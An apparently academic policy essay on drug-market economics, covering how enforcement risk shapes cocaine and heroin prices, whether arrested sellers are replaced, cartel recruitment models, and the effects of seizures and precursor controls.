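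Expected profits can also be negative if sellers underestimate the danger. Caulkins and MacCoun suggest that a new dealer decides to buy, divide and sell one batch of drugs, which typically takes between a few hours and a week, rather than to deal for a year. By their estimate, a dealer has a more than 99 percent chance of finishing one batch without being arrested or killed, but only about a 64 percent chance of getting through a year of 60 batches. Nine out of ten dealers get through their first three months without incident, and many probably conclude that the risk is smaller than they had feared.

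A legal firm that consistently charged less than its costs would go bankrupt, but a dealer who charges too little for the risk of prison still takes in cash and can carry on until the police catch him. Caulkins and MacCoun use this difference to question whether prices track enforcement closely. If enough sellers misjudge the risk, a longer sentence may raise the price by much less than the formula predicts. They offer this as a plausible explanation but have no measurement of how badly sellers misjudge the risk.

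### The risks-and-prices theory

Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman applied similar reasoning to drug markets in "Risks and Prices" (1986), twenty years before Becker and colleagues published their formula. They argued that dealers charge customers for the burdens enforcement imposes on them, including those that aren't financial. Caulkins and Reuter compare dealers to miners and deep-sea divers, who earn more than construction workers doing comparable work in safer places.

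Caulkins and MacCoun set out the assumptions on which the theory depends. People sell drugs mainly to make money. They need little skill or capital to start, and the trade has so many small sellers that none of them gains much by paying to keep others out. New sellers therefore keep entering until dealing, allowing for its dangers, is worth no more to them than their other options. Ordinary business costs are too small to explain the price, so it depends mostly on the risks. If the police make dealing riskier, some people leave or stay out until the price rises enough to compensate the rest for the added risk.

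Enforcement works rather like a tax. If the police seize a third of all shipments, traffickers send 1.5 kilograms for every kilogram that reaches customers, and the price covers the extra half-kilogram. This is the replacement term in Becker and colleagues' formula, with θ equal to 0.5. Reuter and Kleiman also count the risk of being injured or killed by other criminals. The formula has no separate term for violence, though one could include it in the costs of operating illegally.

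The theory helps explain why so much of the price arises close to the customer. Suppose a smuggler wants $100,000 for the risk of carrying 100 kilograms, which adds $1 to the price of each gram. A street dealer who wants $10,000 for a year's risk but sells 500 grams adds $20 per gram. Prices from 1992 follow this pattern. Reuter (1994), in *The organization and measurement of the international drug trade*, reports that a kilogram of cocaine cost $1,050 on export from Colombia and $23,000 on arrival in Miami. In Chicago, a kilogram cost $33,000 when sold whole, $52,000 when sold by the ounce, and $188,000 when sold in the small amounts that users buy.

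### What the price of cocaine paid for in 1990

Caulkins and Reuter (1998), in *What Price Data Tell Us About Drug Markets*, divided the 1990 retail price of cocaine into its components. Their later essay on enforcement and prices gives the following estimates.

| Component | Share of retail price |
|---|---|
| Wholesale price in Colombia | 1% |
| Importing the drug | 12% |
| Retail labour | 13% |
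| Higher-level labour | about 3% |
| Seizures of drugs and assets | 8–11% |
| Money laundering fees | 2–4% |
| Packaging, processing and inventory | about 2% |
| Compensation for risk of prison | 24% |
| Compensation for physical risk | 33% |

Compensation for the risk of prison and physical harm accounts for 57 percent of cocaine's retail price. The cost of importing is also almost entirely payment for risk. In their later essay, Caulkins and Reuter say that a courier company would deliver a kilogram of a legal good from Bogotá to Miami for less than $50. A kilogram of cocaine cost less than $1,500 on export and about $15,000 on arrival in Miami, so smuggling it cost roughly $13,500. Including imports and seizures raises the risk premium to nearly four-fifths of the retail price.

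Some of the labour cost is due to illegality too. Dealers dilute and package cocaine by hand. A simple machine could do the job for far less, but the police could easily find a fixed workshop full of equipment, and losing it would be expensive. Dealers also keep little stock where they sell, and they spend time watching for police and robbers.

The figures for prison and physical risk are much less certain than the courier's price because dealers don't charge customers separately for these risks. Researchers have to estimate how often dealers come to harm and then decide how much money would compensate them. The estimate for violence comes from *Money from Crime* (Reuter, MacCoun and colleagues, 1990), a study of Washington, D.C. in the late 1980s. As Caulkins and MacCoun describe it, a regular dealer there made about $27,000 a year after paying for his drugs. He faced a 22 percent chance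 of prison, with an average stay of 18 months, a 1.4 percent chance of death and a 7 percent chance of serious injury.

The Washington researchers supposed that a dealer would value a year in prison at the $27,000 he would lose in earnings, a 1 percent risk of death at $7,500 and a serious injury at $30,000. On those values, his yearly risks cost him about $8,900 for prison, $10,500 for death and $2,100 for injury. Subtracting these from his $27,000 leaves about $5,500, close to what he could have earned legally in the same hours. The match gives the theory some support, but it depends heavily on the value placed on a life. If dealers wanted only half as much to accept the risk of death, they would be about $5,000 a year better off than the calculation implies.

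Compensation for the risk of violence may also have made up an unusually large part of the price at that time. Caulkins and Reuter note that the cocaine market was then near its peak and had attracted many violent young men. Sellers and users have since grown older, and violent crime overall has fallen. Caulkins and Reuter also mention a theoretical model in which arresting violent dealers lowers drug prices, because the remaining dealers face less danger and need less compensation. Such enforcement could therefore slightly increase drug use while reducing killings.

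### How a cost at the border reaches the street

Knowing each cost is not enough to predict how the retail price will change when one of them rises. Caulkins and Reuter consider heroin that costs $50,000 a kilogram at the Mexican border and the equivalent of $500,000 on the street. Suppose that tighter border controls raise the import price by half, to $75,000.

If later dealers add their usual dollar amounts, the extra $25,000 raises the street price to about $525,000, an increase of 5 percent. Dealers would have to add slightly more, since they lose some heroin along the way. But many of their costs might depend on the drug's value rather than its weight. For example, an employee has more reason to steal a package worth $75,000 than one worth $50,000. If every later cost rose in proportion, the street price would also rise by half, to $750,000.

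With an elasticity of −0.5, the first outcome would reduce consumption by about 2 percent and the second by about 18 percent. Wholesale and retail cocaine prices moved in proportion in the 1980s and early 1990s, which appears to support the second model. However, both prices were falling for most of that period, and the same outside causes could have lowered them both. Caulkins and Reuter think the truth may lie between the two models.

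### Miron's objection

Dividing a drug's street price by the price farmers receive is not a reliable substitute for these components, because legal goods can also have large markups. Miron calculated this ratio for cocaine, heroin and ordinary goods in *The Effect of Drug Prohibition on Drug Prices*. The coca leaf for one pure gram of cocaine cost about 50 cents in Peru, and the gram sold for $122 in the United States, or 262 times as much. For heroin, the ratio to the price of opium was 844. Beer in a Boston bar cost 556 times as much as the barley in it, and a cup of hot chocolate cost 441 times as much as the cocoa beans.

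Transporting, processing and selling legal goods also raises their prices, so a large markup does not prove that a ban caused it. Miron's estimate of the effect of prohibition depends on which legal good he uses for comparison. Ground coffee in a shop costs 3 to 3.5 times the farm price. If legal cocaine had the same markup, illegal cocaine would cost about 80 times the legal price. An espresso costs 126 to 148 times the farm price. If legal drugs had that markup, illegal cocaine would cost only about twice the legal price, and illegal heroin six times.

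Miron finds the espresso comparison plausible because users buy drugs in small, processed amounts, though he concedes that a coffee shop differs from a crack house in many ways. The comparison probably understates the effect of prohibition. Most of the price of an espresso covers staff and premises, and there is little reason to expect those costs to rise in proportion to the value of the raw material. The espresso ratio implies that legal cocaine would cost around $60 a gram, which seems high for something a courier could carry across the Caribbean for 5 cents a gram.

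His other method avoids this difficulty by using the price of legal cocaine, which American doctors use as a local anaesthetic. In wholesale catalogues and price lists, it cost about as much as black-market cocaine. But only one company made it in bulk in the United States, and the Drug Enforcement Administration found that European prices were just 13 to 22 percent of the American price. After adjusting for this monopoly, Miron estimates that black-market cocaine costs four times what it would in a competitive legal market. American doctors do not prescribe heroin, so he started from the price of heroin sold for research. He assumed that pharmaceutical heroin would be cheaper than research heroin by the same factor as for morphine, and that the monopoly markup was the same as for cocaine. This gave an estimate that black-market heroin costs 19 times what it would in a competitive legal market.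 A separate calculation from the price of medical morphine gave 13 times.

Miron also objects to comparing prohibition with a market free of taxes and rules. Legal companies pay taxes, meet safety standards and spend money on advertising, while drug dealers avoid most of these costs. He estimates that these costs roughly double the price of legal goods. In the earlier example, the illegal price of $62.50 was more than six times the legal cost of $10. If taxes and regulation raised the legal price to $20, the illegal price would be only about three times as high. The $10 figure is right for measuring the burden of illegality on sellers, but someone deciding whether to legalise a drug should use the price customers would pay.

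Miron puts the black-market price at 2 to 4 times the legal price for cocaine and 6 to 19 times for heroin. He contrasts this with earlier estimates of 10 to 40 times for cocaine and hundreds of times for heroin. His range for cocaine can be reconciled with Caulkins and Reuter's breakdown of the 1990 price. Without the risk premium and money laundering fees, about a fifth of that price would remain. If taxes and regulation then doubled the remainder, illegal cocaine would cost about 2.5 times as much as legal cocaine. Legal firms would presumably also replace hand-packing and furtive street sales with machines and shops, which would raise the multiple.

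Even by Miron's lower estimates, prohibition raises prices substantially. These estimates do not show how much a longer sentence or a higher risk of arrest would add to the price when a ban is already in force. In the formula, either change raises the price further. But Pollack and Reuter (2014), in *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?*, found little evidence that this happens in practice, and the few studies they could draw on had serious weaknesses.

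## Predicting whether arrested sellers will be replaced

According to Bushway and Reuter (2011), in *Deterrence, Economics, and the Context of Drug Markets*, the usual explanation for why imprisoning more dealers did not raise American cocaine prices is that locking up one dealer makes room for another. How well this explanation holds depends on the dealer's job. Almost anyone can sell vials of crack on a street corner, but few people can arrange a shipment from Colombia.

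### What a successor needs

Whether someone will take over from an arrested seller depends on how many people could do the job and what they could earn elsewhere. It also depends on how long the job takes to learn, whether a successor can reach the old customers and suppliers, and whether anyone outside the business would notice the vacancy.

A street seller of crack is easy to replace on nearly all these counts. He needs little training, his boss provides the drug, and his customers come to a known corner, where anyone passing can see that nobody is serving them. A private dealer can be much harder to replace. Richard Curtis, the ethnographer who described the New York crack crew to the National Research Council, also knew of a classical musician who sold cocaine in midtown Manhattan, often to people in the fashion industry. The musician knew how pure each client wanted the drug and prepared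 it accordingly. If the police had arrested him, few other dealers would have known who his clients were. The clients might also have struggled to find a new dealer, since first-time buyers of purer cocaine in New York usually had to go through a broker.

The evidence on what else sellers could earn is mixed. Most of the New York dealers Curtis knew had legal jobs and sold drugs on the side. But a study of Central Harlem in the 1980s, which the Council also reviewed, concluded that most sellers there might otherwise have been jobless or committed other crimes. Higher legal wages would do little to reduce the number of such recruits. Neither study used a representative sample of dealers.

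Experienced sellers may also come from other illegal trades. A 2018 Marginal Revolution blog post, *Displacement in the Criminal Labor Market*, quotes a study of people leaving prison in three states that legalised marijuana. Legalisation raised the share of marijuana offenders who reoffended within nine months by 6 percentage points, from a base of 10 percent. Some dealers who lost their trade apparently turned to other crimes, and they could presumably fill vacancies in other drug markets.

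### Colleagues, rivals and newcomers

A colleague can usually replace an arrested seller fastest because he already has a connection to the supplier and knows the customers. If the twelve sellers in the New York crew sold equal amounts, the other eleven could have made up for one arrest by each selling about 9 percent more. If the police had arrested six at once, the remaining six would have had to double their sales, which is much harder.

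A rival dealer has his own supplier, but the arrested seller's customers have to find him. In a survey cited by the National Research Council, arrested cocaine users in six American cities knew an average of 7 to 26 dealers, depending on the city and the form of cocaine. Someone who knows seven dealers can call another when one disappears, so even arresting an entire crew may hardly affect access to the drug. But distance can keep buyers from switching dealers. Curtis observed that buyers in midtown Manhattan tended not to travel to Harlem, even though drugs were cheaper there.

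A newcomer is normally the slowest replacement for an arrested seller because he has to find a supplier, learn the work and win customers. He also adds to the number of people involved in crime, whereas a colleague who replaces the seller by working longer hours does not. A study that looks only for newcomers will therefore miss much of the replacement.

### Whether imprisonment brings in new sellers

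In *The Replacements*, Torres, D'Alessio and Stolzenberg (2021) tested whether imprisoning established drug offenders reduces competition and so encourages novices to start selling. They used a multilevel model, which combines data on individuals with data on the groups they belong to. When the drug incarceration rate rose by one unit, the odds that prosecutors would charge a first-time offender with selling drugs rose by 15 percent.

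The 15 percent figure is the increase in the odds that a first-time offender was charged with selling, not the share of prisoners whom newcomers replaced. If prosecutors had been charging 10 percent of first-time offenders with selling, the increase would raise that share to about 11.3 percent. Calculating a replacement rate would also require the number of first-time offenders and the number of additional prisoners. The outcome measured is prosecution, which depends on the police as well as on sellers. More aggressive drug policing could send more established dealers to prison and more novices to court, even if no novice had started selling because of a vacancy.

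An earlier argument by the criminologist Alfred Blumstein, which the National Research Council describes, has a similar weakness. Drug arrests of non-white adults began to grow in 1980, but those of non-white juveniles grew sharply only after 1985. The juvenile arrest rate almost tripled by 1989, as did the national incarceration rate for drug offences. Blumstein thought dealers were recruiting juveniles to replace imprisoned adults and to meet growing demand. The timing is consistent with this, but growing demand would have created jobs for juveniles even if no adults had gone to prison.

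The Council's 2001 committee considered the extent and speed of replacement to be open questions. Its 2014 review went further, stating that research consistently shows new recruits quickly replacing arrested dealers. But the review's main example, the Milwaukee corner with 94 arrests in three months, has no count of sales before and after. It also notes that the United States has no national statistics on the overall level of drug crime over time. The evidence makes rapid replacement of street sellers very plausible, but doesn't establish how complete it is.

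### What street sellers earn

The best data on pay come from monthly accounts that a gang leader kept for four years, which Levitt and Venkatesh (2000) analysed in *An Economic Analysis of a Drug-Selling Gang's Finances*. The gang's average wage rose from about $6 an hour to $11, but the leaders earned far more than the other members. The street sellers made between $2.50 and $7.10 an hour in 1995 dollars, and some lived with their mothers because they couldn't afford to move out (Everyday Sociology Blog, 2008).

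Levitt and Venkatesh found that gang members earned somewhat more on average than they could have legally, but that the enormous risks more than offset the difference. They concluded that the main economic motive was the prospect of becoming rich later. If so, the leader's visible wealth helps recruit street sellers, and the gang can fill a dangerous job without paying much. Current pay still had some influence, since members did less legal work in the final year of the study, when their gang wages rose substantially.

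Not all dealers are poorly paid. Rodgers (2017), in *Why do drug dealers still live with their moms*, found that people involved in dealing in Managua, Nicaragua, earned much more than the median local wage. He attributes the contrast with Chicago partly to the local labour market and partly to a less centralised drug trade. Earnings within a city also vary with the hours worked. A review published by the Open Society Foundations, a philanthropic network, reported that the median seller in Washington, D.C., made $721 a month, or about $8,700 a year. Regular dealers there earned far more, at $27,000 a year, presumably because many of the others sold only occasionally.

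### A model of cartel recruitment

Mexican cartels lose thousands of members a year to prison and killings, yet they have survived for decades. In *Reducing cartel recruitment is the only way to lower violence in Mexico* (Science, 2023), Prieto-Curiel, Campedelli and Hope tried to estimate how many people the cartels must recruit. Nobody has a membership list, so they inferred the numbers from national records of homicides, missing persons and imprisonments.

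Their model follows 150 cartels. Each gains recruits in proportion to its size and loses members to arrests, fights with other cartels and internal splits. The researchers chose the rates that best reproduced the estimated deaths and arrests. They calculated that the cartels had 175,000 members in 2022, up from 115,000 in 2012. In 2021, the cartels recruited 19,300 people and lost 6,500 to conflict and 5,700 to prison, a net gain of about 7,000.

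The researchers then projected how membership and deaths would change between 2022 and 2027.

| Scenario | Cartel members | Weekly cartel deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Trends continue | +26% | +40% |
| Arrests double | +6% | +8% |
| Recruitment halves | −11% | −25% |

In the 2027 projections by Prieto-Curiel and colleagues, doubling arrests leaves the cartels about 16 percent smaller and reduces deaths by about 23 percent, compared with letting trends continue. In their abstract, they state that imprisoning more members would increase both homicides and membership, but that is true only in comparison with 2022.

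The model also doesn't include replacement in the sense of someone taking a vacant job. Recruitment depends only on how many members a cartel already has, so a cartel recruits slightly fewer people after losing a member to prison. Neither wages nor drug sales appear in the equations. The cartels recruited more than three people for every member the state imprisoned, but this does not show that the arrests led any of them to join. Pay probably attracted some. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), Prieto-Curiel says that entry-level cartel jobs pay at least 50 percent more than Mexico's minimum wage.

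The mathematician Raúl Rojas criticised the model's assumptions in *Reducing cartel recruitment and upholding the rule of law* (2023), pointing out that the researchers guessed that cartel members accounted for 10 percent of the country's killed and missing and 5 percent of its imprisonments. The researchers varied these shares only modestly, obtaining between 160,000 and 185,000 members. Their tests covered between 45,000 and 65,000 imprisoned members over the decade, so they did not consider what would happen if the true number were twice as high.

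Rojas also argues that researchers can use the cartels' losses to estimate how many recruits they need, but not how many members they have. A 1 percent recruitment rate among 100,000 members brings in as many people as a 2 percent rate among 50,000. He adds that the paper's title is wrong even if its model is right, because doubling arrests and halving recruitment together would work better than either alone.

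Homicides have since fallen, contrary to the forecast. El Imparcial's *Los homicidios dolosos en México cayeron 46%* (2026) reports that they fell from 86.9 a day in September 2024 to 47.3 in May 2026, while the government arrested more than 56,000 people for serious crimes. *Intentional Homicides Fell 50 Percent Between September 2024 and October 2026* (Sánchez Jiménez and Olivares Alonso, 2026) reports that the decline had reached 50 percent by October. These are the government's own figures, and they cover all homicides, whereas the model forecasts deaths of cartel members and includes missing people. They are a good reason not to rely on the model's prediction that violence would rise even if arrests doubled, though they don't prove that the arrests caused the decline.

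### Why deterrence can survive full replacement

Full replacement cancels the effect of removing a dealer, since someone else makes all his sales. But imprisonment can also deter, because the next dealer knows the police could arrest him too. Bushway and Reuter suggest that an arrest may leave a gap that nobody will fill until the risk premium rises. Sales then fall even though someone has filled the vacancy.

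Suppose 100 dealers each sell 100 doses a week at $10. Tougher policing makes dealing riskier, so each dealer wants another $50 a week, which raises the price to $10.50. With an elasticity of −0.5, purchases fall by 2.4 percent, which leaves enough work for about 98 dealers. A new dealer may then replace every one who goes to prison, but the market stays 2.4 percent smaller for as long as the extra risk lasts.

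This kind of deterrence may put more dealers in prison. Bushway and Reuter consider an increase in the chance of arrest from 2 to 3 percent when demand has an elasticity of −0.3. Unless the number of dealers falls by a third, the police will arrest more of them than before. If each dealer kept selling the same amount, the price would have to almost quadruple to reduce the number of dealers by a third.

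However, many dealers are also heavy users, so imprisoning them removes some demand as well as supply. If the market becomes small enough, buyers and sellers may also have trouble finding each other, which further raises the full price.

If sellers underestimate the danger, as Caulkins and MacCoun suspect, tougher enforcement may not lead them to demand more money. In that case, the price won't rise, and full replacement of arrested sellers will leave sales unchanged.

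### Where replacement is slow or partial

The National Research Council expected importers and large wholesalers to be the hardest people in the drug trade to replace. An importer needs contacts in producing and transit countries, as well as money for bribes, couriers and planes, while a New York crew boss could start with one kilogram of cocaine for $20,000. This reasoning is plausible, but the Council had no measurements of how long it took to replace an importer.

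An importer's rare skills and contacts make him hard to replace only if his deputies and rivals lack them. A deputy who has met the suppliers can take over quickly, and a rival with spare capacity on his own route can carry more. An arrest is more likely to disrupt the trade when it depends on a single person, such as a broker whom both sides trust and who never introduces them to each other. But trust doesn't always depend on one individual. Curtis and a colleague concluded that police operations were least likely to succeed against groups bound by family, ethnicity or neighbourhood, where a relative can presumably vouch for a successor.

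A scarce input can limit the whole trade, however many people want to sell. Dealers make crack from powder cocaine, so a shortage of powder reduces the supply of both. New street sellers can't make up for the shortage unless someone finds another source. With LSD and the chemicals used to make fentanyl, discussed above, the ability to produce also matters more than the number of willing sellers.

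### How removing a leader can change violence without changing supply

On 22 February 2026, Mexican forces killed Nemesio Oseguera Cervantes, known as El Mencho, who led the Jalisco New Generation Cartel. The cartel retaliated at once. ACLED's *Mexico* (2026), a comment from a group that monitors political violence, cites reports of roadblocks, arson and other violence in at least 20 states.

A leader's death leaves the laboratories, smuggling routes and customers in place, but it can end agreement about who controls them. Deputies may fight over the succession and rivals may try to seize territory, while the same quantity of drugs continues to cross the border. New Lines Institute's *With a Kingpin's Death, Mexico Crosses a Cartel Red Line* therefore warned that the killing would not necessarily reduce the flow of drugs to the United States, and that the cartel would probably fragment, bringing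 new waves of violence.

Janes' *Death of CJNG leader very likely to exacerbate violence* (2026), from a defence intelligence company, predicted that violence would worsen in several states in the long term. The national figures do not show this. July had the lowest average number of daily homicides since 2015, according to Corona (2026), in *Caen homicidios 51% en gestión de Sheinbaum*. Violence may still have risen in particular places after February. The government's claim that all 32 states have improved is a comparison with 2024, so it does not rule this out. Homicide figures also don't measure whether the cartel is selling fewer drugs. An analyst would need data on quantities, or at least on prices adjusted for purity, to determine that.

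### Estimating a replacement rate

The replacement rate is the share of the arrested sellers' sales that other people take over within a given period. If A is what the arrested sellers would have sold, S₀ is what the whole market would have sold without the arrests, and S₁ is what it actually sold, then

Replacement rate = 1 − (S₀ − S₁) ÷ A

Suppose the police arrest 20 sellers who together sold 2,000 of the 10,000 doses that a neighbourhood bought each week. An analyst interviews buyers before the arrests and again a month later, asking how much they buy and from whom.

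| Weekly doses sold by | Before | A month later |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested sellers | 2,000 | 0 |
| Their colleagues | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| Rivals | 7,000 | 7,500 |
| Newcomers | 0 | 300 |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,400 |

If sales would otherwise have stayed at 10,000, the market lost 600 doses and the replacement rate is 70 percent. Colleagues account for 30 percentage points of that, rivals for 25 and newcomers for 15. If the analyst had counted people instead of doses and found 20 newcomers, replacement would have looked complete, even though each newcomer sold only 15 doses a week.

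S₀ is the hardest number to estimate. If sales in similar neighbourhoods without arrests grew by 5 percent that month, the market would have reached 10,500 doses without the arrests, and the arrested sellers would have sold 2,100 of them. In that case, the arrests reduced sales by 1,100 doses, and the replacement rate is only 48 percent. Growing demand can make replacement look more complete than it is, which is the difficulty with Blumstein's juvenile recruits.

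Entry figures need a similar correction, because some people would have started selling anyway. Suppose 30 people normally enter a market each year and 30 leave. In a year when the police arrest 40 more sellers than usual, 50 people enter. Only 20 of those entrants are additional, so newcomers replaced at most half of the 40 additional sellers arrested.

Arrest figures are a poor substitute for a count of sellers. The National Research Council found no statistically valid method of counting the dealers in a city. Arrests rise when the police work harder as well as when more people sell, so arrests at one corner can hold steady while the market shrinks. Even if sales at that corner do recover, the buyers may have come from another corner where the police also made arrests, so the analyst has to measure an area large enough to include both.

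Overestimating what the arrested sellers sold also makes the replacement rate look too high. Suppose two partners together sell 200 doses a week and the police arrest one of them. If he was responsible for 100 of those doses and total sales fall by 50, the replacement rate is 50 percent. An analyst who credits him with all 200 doses would put it at 75 percent.

The measured effect of arrests also depends on when an analyst looks. Suppose that in the same neighbourhood nobody replaced the 20 arrested sellers in the first week, others took over half their sales in the second, and others made all of those sales from the third. The arrests would have prevented 3,000 sales, but an analyst who arrived in the third week would see no effect. After the arrest of an importer, an analyst can also look too early, because dealers can keep selling from stock for a while. Normal sales in the first weeks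 may mean only that the shortage has not yet reached buyers.

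## Choosing measures that could shrink the market

According to the price formula above, a higher risk of prison should make an illegal good more expensive. But Caulkins and Reuter observed that the price of cocaine in the United States fell by three-quarters between 1985 and 2005, while a seller's risk of prison plausibly rose more than fivefold. Before spending more on arrests, a government needs to know why the price fell and whether another measure would work better.

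### Why cocaine became cheaper as punishment grew

The risk each seller takes depends on the size of the market as well as the number of people in prison. If sales grow tenfold while enforcement grows fivefold, the risk per kilogram sold falls by half. Kleiman called this "enforcement swamping". It may explain some of the fall in price in the early 1980s, when cocaine sales perhaps grew faster than imprisonment. It can't explain the later years, because between 1988 and 2000 the estimated number of chronic cocaine users fell by about a third while the number of people locked up for drug offences kept rising.

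Caulkins and Reuter attribute the fall in price during the 1980s mainly to the growth of the market. Smugglers were finding new routes, and street-corner dealers were taking over from fairly affluent people who had supplied friends in nightclubs. Working on a larger scale may have cut costs by more than the added risk of prison raised them. The price fell more slowly after 1990, perhaps because demand weakened and dealers faced less violence. Released prisoners may also have helped keep prices down, since people with a criminal record struggle to find legal work and may go back to dealing.

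Enforcement may still have raised the price above what it would otherwise have been. The price could fall overall even if tougher punishment added 10 to 15 percent, as Kuziemko and Levitt estimate. A comparison between countries also suggests some effect. In Caulkins and Reuter's figures, the price per gram rises by about 35 percent when British dealers divide cocaine into lots a tenth of the size, and by roughly 50 to 90 percent when American dealers do. Tougher American enforcement would produce such a difference, although the two countries differ in other ways too.

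Caulkins and Reuter conclude that a ban with modest enforcement keeps prices far above their legal level, and that tougher enforcement adds little in an established market. Many of the costs of illegality, such as packing drugs by hand, arise as soon as the police pay some attention to the trade, and doubling the number of officers would not double them. They suggest that the United States could cut its number of drug prisoners from 500,000 to 250,000 without a large effect on drug use, and would still be much tougher than it was under President Reagan.

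Pollack and Reuter reviewed studies of enforcement at every stage from production to retail. They found little evidence that a higher risk of arrest, prison or seizure raises prices, even at the targeted stage, and some weak evidence that it doesn't. They accept that the research justifies only an agnostic position. But governments imprison hundreds of thousands of people partly because they believe that this raises prices, and Pollack and Reuter argue that some wealthy countries should probably spend less on enforcement until someone can show that it does. The British *Analysis of the UK Government's 10-Year Drugs Strategy* also finds no sign that arresting dealers or seizing drugs affects supply in the long term.

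Zohar, summarising the UN's World Drug Report for 2026, writes that cocaine production reached about 4,100 tonnes in 2024, four times as much as a decade earlier, and that purity is rising and prices are falling in many markets.

### Sellers' costs and buyers' trouble

Two measures that reduce sales equally can have opposite effects on sellers' revenue. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that a dose costs $10 and buyers count the trouble and risk of buying it as another $10. The full price is then $20, and people buy 1,000 doses a week. Suppose also that demand has an elasticity of −1 with respect to the full price, which at these prices means about −0.5 with respect to the money price. A government wants to cut sales to 800 doses a week.

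| Measure | Money price | Buyer's trouble | Doses sold | Sellers' revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $10 | $10 | 1,000 | $10,000 |
| Raise sellers' costs by $5 a dose | $15 | $10 | 800 | $12,000 |
| Raise buyers' trouble by $5 a dose | $10 | $15 | 800 | $8,000 |
| Treat users who bought 200 doses | $10 | $10 | 800 | $8,000 |

Arresting sellers, seizing goods and restricting inputs all work mainly by raising sellers' costs, so they increase criminals' revenue when demand is inelastic. Measures aimed at buyers reduce that revenue.

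### Arresting sellers

Even a large crackdown removes only a small share of retail sellers. Caulkins and Reuter estimate that about a million Americans sold cocaine at retail each year, or roughly 3,300 in a metropolitan area of a million people. Police departments consider a few hundred arrests at once a big operation, but that is only about a tenth of the area's sellers. Caulkins and Reuter know of no clear case in which arresting many dealers at once disrupted a market.

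A credible threat may achieve more than arrests. In High Point, North Carolina, the police gathered evidence against established dealers and then used it to persuade them to quit. Crackdowns have also driven dealers off the street. Dealers can sell openly at tolerable risk when dozens of others do the same, but one who did so alone would soon be in jail. Enough pressure can therefore push them all indoors or onto the phone, and they stay there because nobody wants to be the first to return. Caulkins and Reuter count this as a real success for the neighbourhood, although users may buy about as much as before.

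The choice of target also affects the price. Becker and colleagues argue that enforcement is more efficient against marginal producers, who barely find the trade worthwhile, than against those with an advantage. In the earlier example, ordinary smugglers set the price at $62.50, and one with a better route made an extra profit. If the police make his route as dangerous as everyone else's, he loses the extra profit but the price stays at $62.50. This assumes that ordinary smugglers can expand to cover his sales. If he controls something the others can't replace, as the LSD producer did, removing him can reduce supply.

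### Seizing goods

Traffickers can replace a seized shipment for less than the street value that police often announce. If heroin costs $50,000 a kilogram at the border and $500,000 on the street, seizing 100 kilograms at the border costs the owner about $5 million, although users would have paid $50 million.

Three heroin seizures in 2000, all from one organisation that supplied Australia and Canada, suggest that a seizure might matter more when it also reduces smuggling capacity. The authorities found 126 kilograms at Bangkok airport in January, but the organisation kept operating. They found about 100 kilograms in Vancouver in September, and researchers detected no change in the city's heroin market over the next 30 days. But the Vancouver case led investigators to a front company in Fiji, which they dismantled in October, seizing another 357 kilograms. According to the Australian police,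 this exposed the method of concealment and removed important smugglers. Australia's heroin supply collapsed soon afterwards, and Caulkins and Reuter think the loss of smuggling capacity may have mattered more than the loss of heroin.

Regular seizures can still raise the import price, and the effect on users depends on how later dealers respond. In the heroin example above, a 50 percent increase at the border raised the street price by about 5 percent if dealers' costs add a fixed amount to the import price, and by 50 percent if they multiply it by a fixed factor. This also determines who earns more. Suppose users had been buying 100 kilograms and their price elasticity of demand is −0.5.

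| | Before | Costs add | Costs multiply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street price per kilogram | $500,000 | $525,000 | $750,000 |
| Kilograms sold | 100 | 97.6 | 81.6 |
| Users' spending | $50.0m | $51.2m | $61.2m |
| Paid to importers | $5.0m | $7.3m | $6.1m |
| Left for later dealers | $45.0m | $43.9m | $55.1m |

If each dealer adds a fixed amount per kilogram to the price, importers collect more money and later dealers collect slightly less, because the later dealers sell fewer kilograms at the same margin. If each dealer adds a percentage instead, everyone in the chain takes in more money.

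Most studies of border enforcement have assumed that costs add. On that assumption, Reuter and two colleagues projected in 1988 that doubling the import price of cocaine or marijuana would raise the retail price by only 10 to 20 percent. Studies of this kind concluded that border enforcement is less cost-effective than treatment or domestic policing. If costs multiply instead, those studies understated what border enforcement can achieve. Caulkins and Reuter mention a compromise in which costs add near the start of the supply chain, where drugs are cheap, and multiply near the end. That would make enforcement in producing countries even less promising, since farmers and exporters there receive only 1 or 2 percent of the retail price.

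### Restricting an input

When suppliers all depend on the same input, a government can raise everyone's costs at once. Methamphetamine makers need precursor chemicals, which also have lawful uses, such as in cold medicines. In mid-1995 the American government disrupted their supply. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, found that the price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90 to 20 percent. Hospital admissions related to amphetamines fell by 50 percent, and methamphetamine use among people who had been arrested fell by 55 percent.

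If admissions tracked consumption and the tripled price already accounts for purity, demand had a price elasticity of about −0.6, and sellers' revenue rose by half during the shortage. Both assumptions are rough. Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime. One possible explanation is that the remaining users needed more money.

The shortage did not last. Citing this research, Caulkins and Reuter say that prices usually return to normal within a year or two of a disruption, as suppliers change their methods or find new sources.

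Later restrictions closed many small laboratories without clearly reducing the supply of the drug. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, estimate that state limits on over-the-counter medicines cut the number of laboratories by 36 percent. D'Este estimates a 37 percent cut and finds only a short-term spike in prices, but also finds that property and violent crime fell by 8 to 16 percent. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker study a stricter law that required a prescription. They find no evidence that it affected methamphetamine prices, and suggest that production may have moved out of state.

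Restricting an input can also change who runs the trade. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* finds that organised crime and foreign nationals became more involved in the Czech market, which small producers had dominated, after the government regulated precursors. A large group can import chemicals more easily than someone who makes methamphetamine for his friends. Restrictions therefore work best on inputs that nobody can make, smuggle or do without, which is not true of methamphetamine precursors.

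### How long supply shocks have lasted

Caulkins and Reuter collected prices from the best-documented disruptions. All are for a pure gram.

| Market | Before | During | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cocaine, 1989 to 1990 | $190 | $235 | 24% |
| US crack, 1989 to 1990 | $198 | $255 | 28% |
| US methamphetamine, 1994 to 1995 | $160 | $254 | 59% |
| US methamphetamine, 1997 to 1998 | $178 | $256 | 44% |
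| Australian heroin, 2000 to 2001 | $750 | $2,250 | 200% |

These yearly averages understate the peaks. Cocaine prices were 50 to 100 percent above normal at the worst point of the 1989–90 shortage, which lasted about 18 months. The shortage apparently resulted from American efforts combined with the Colombian government's war against the Medellín traffickers.

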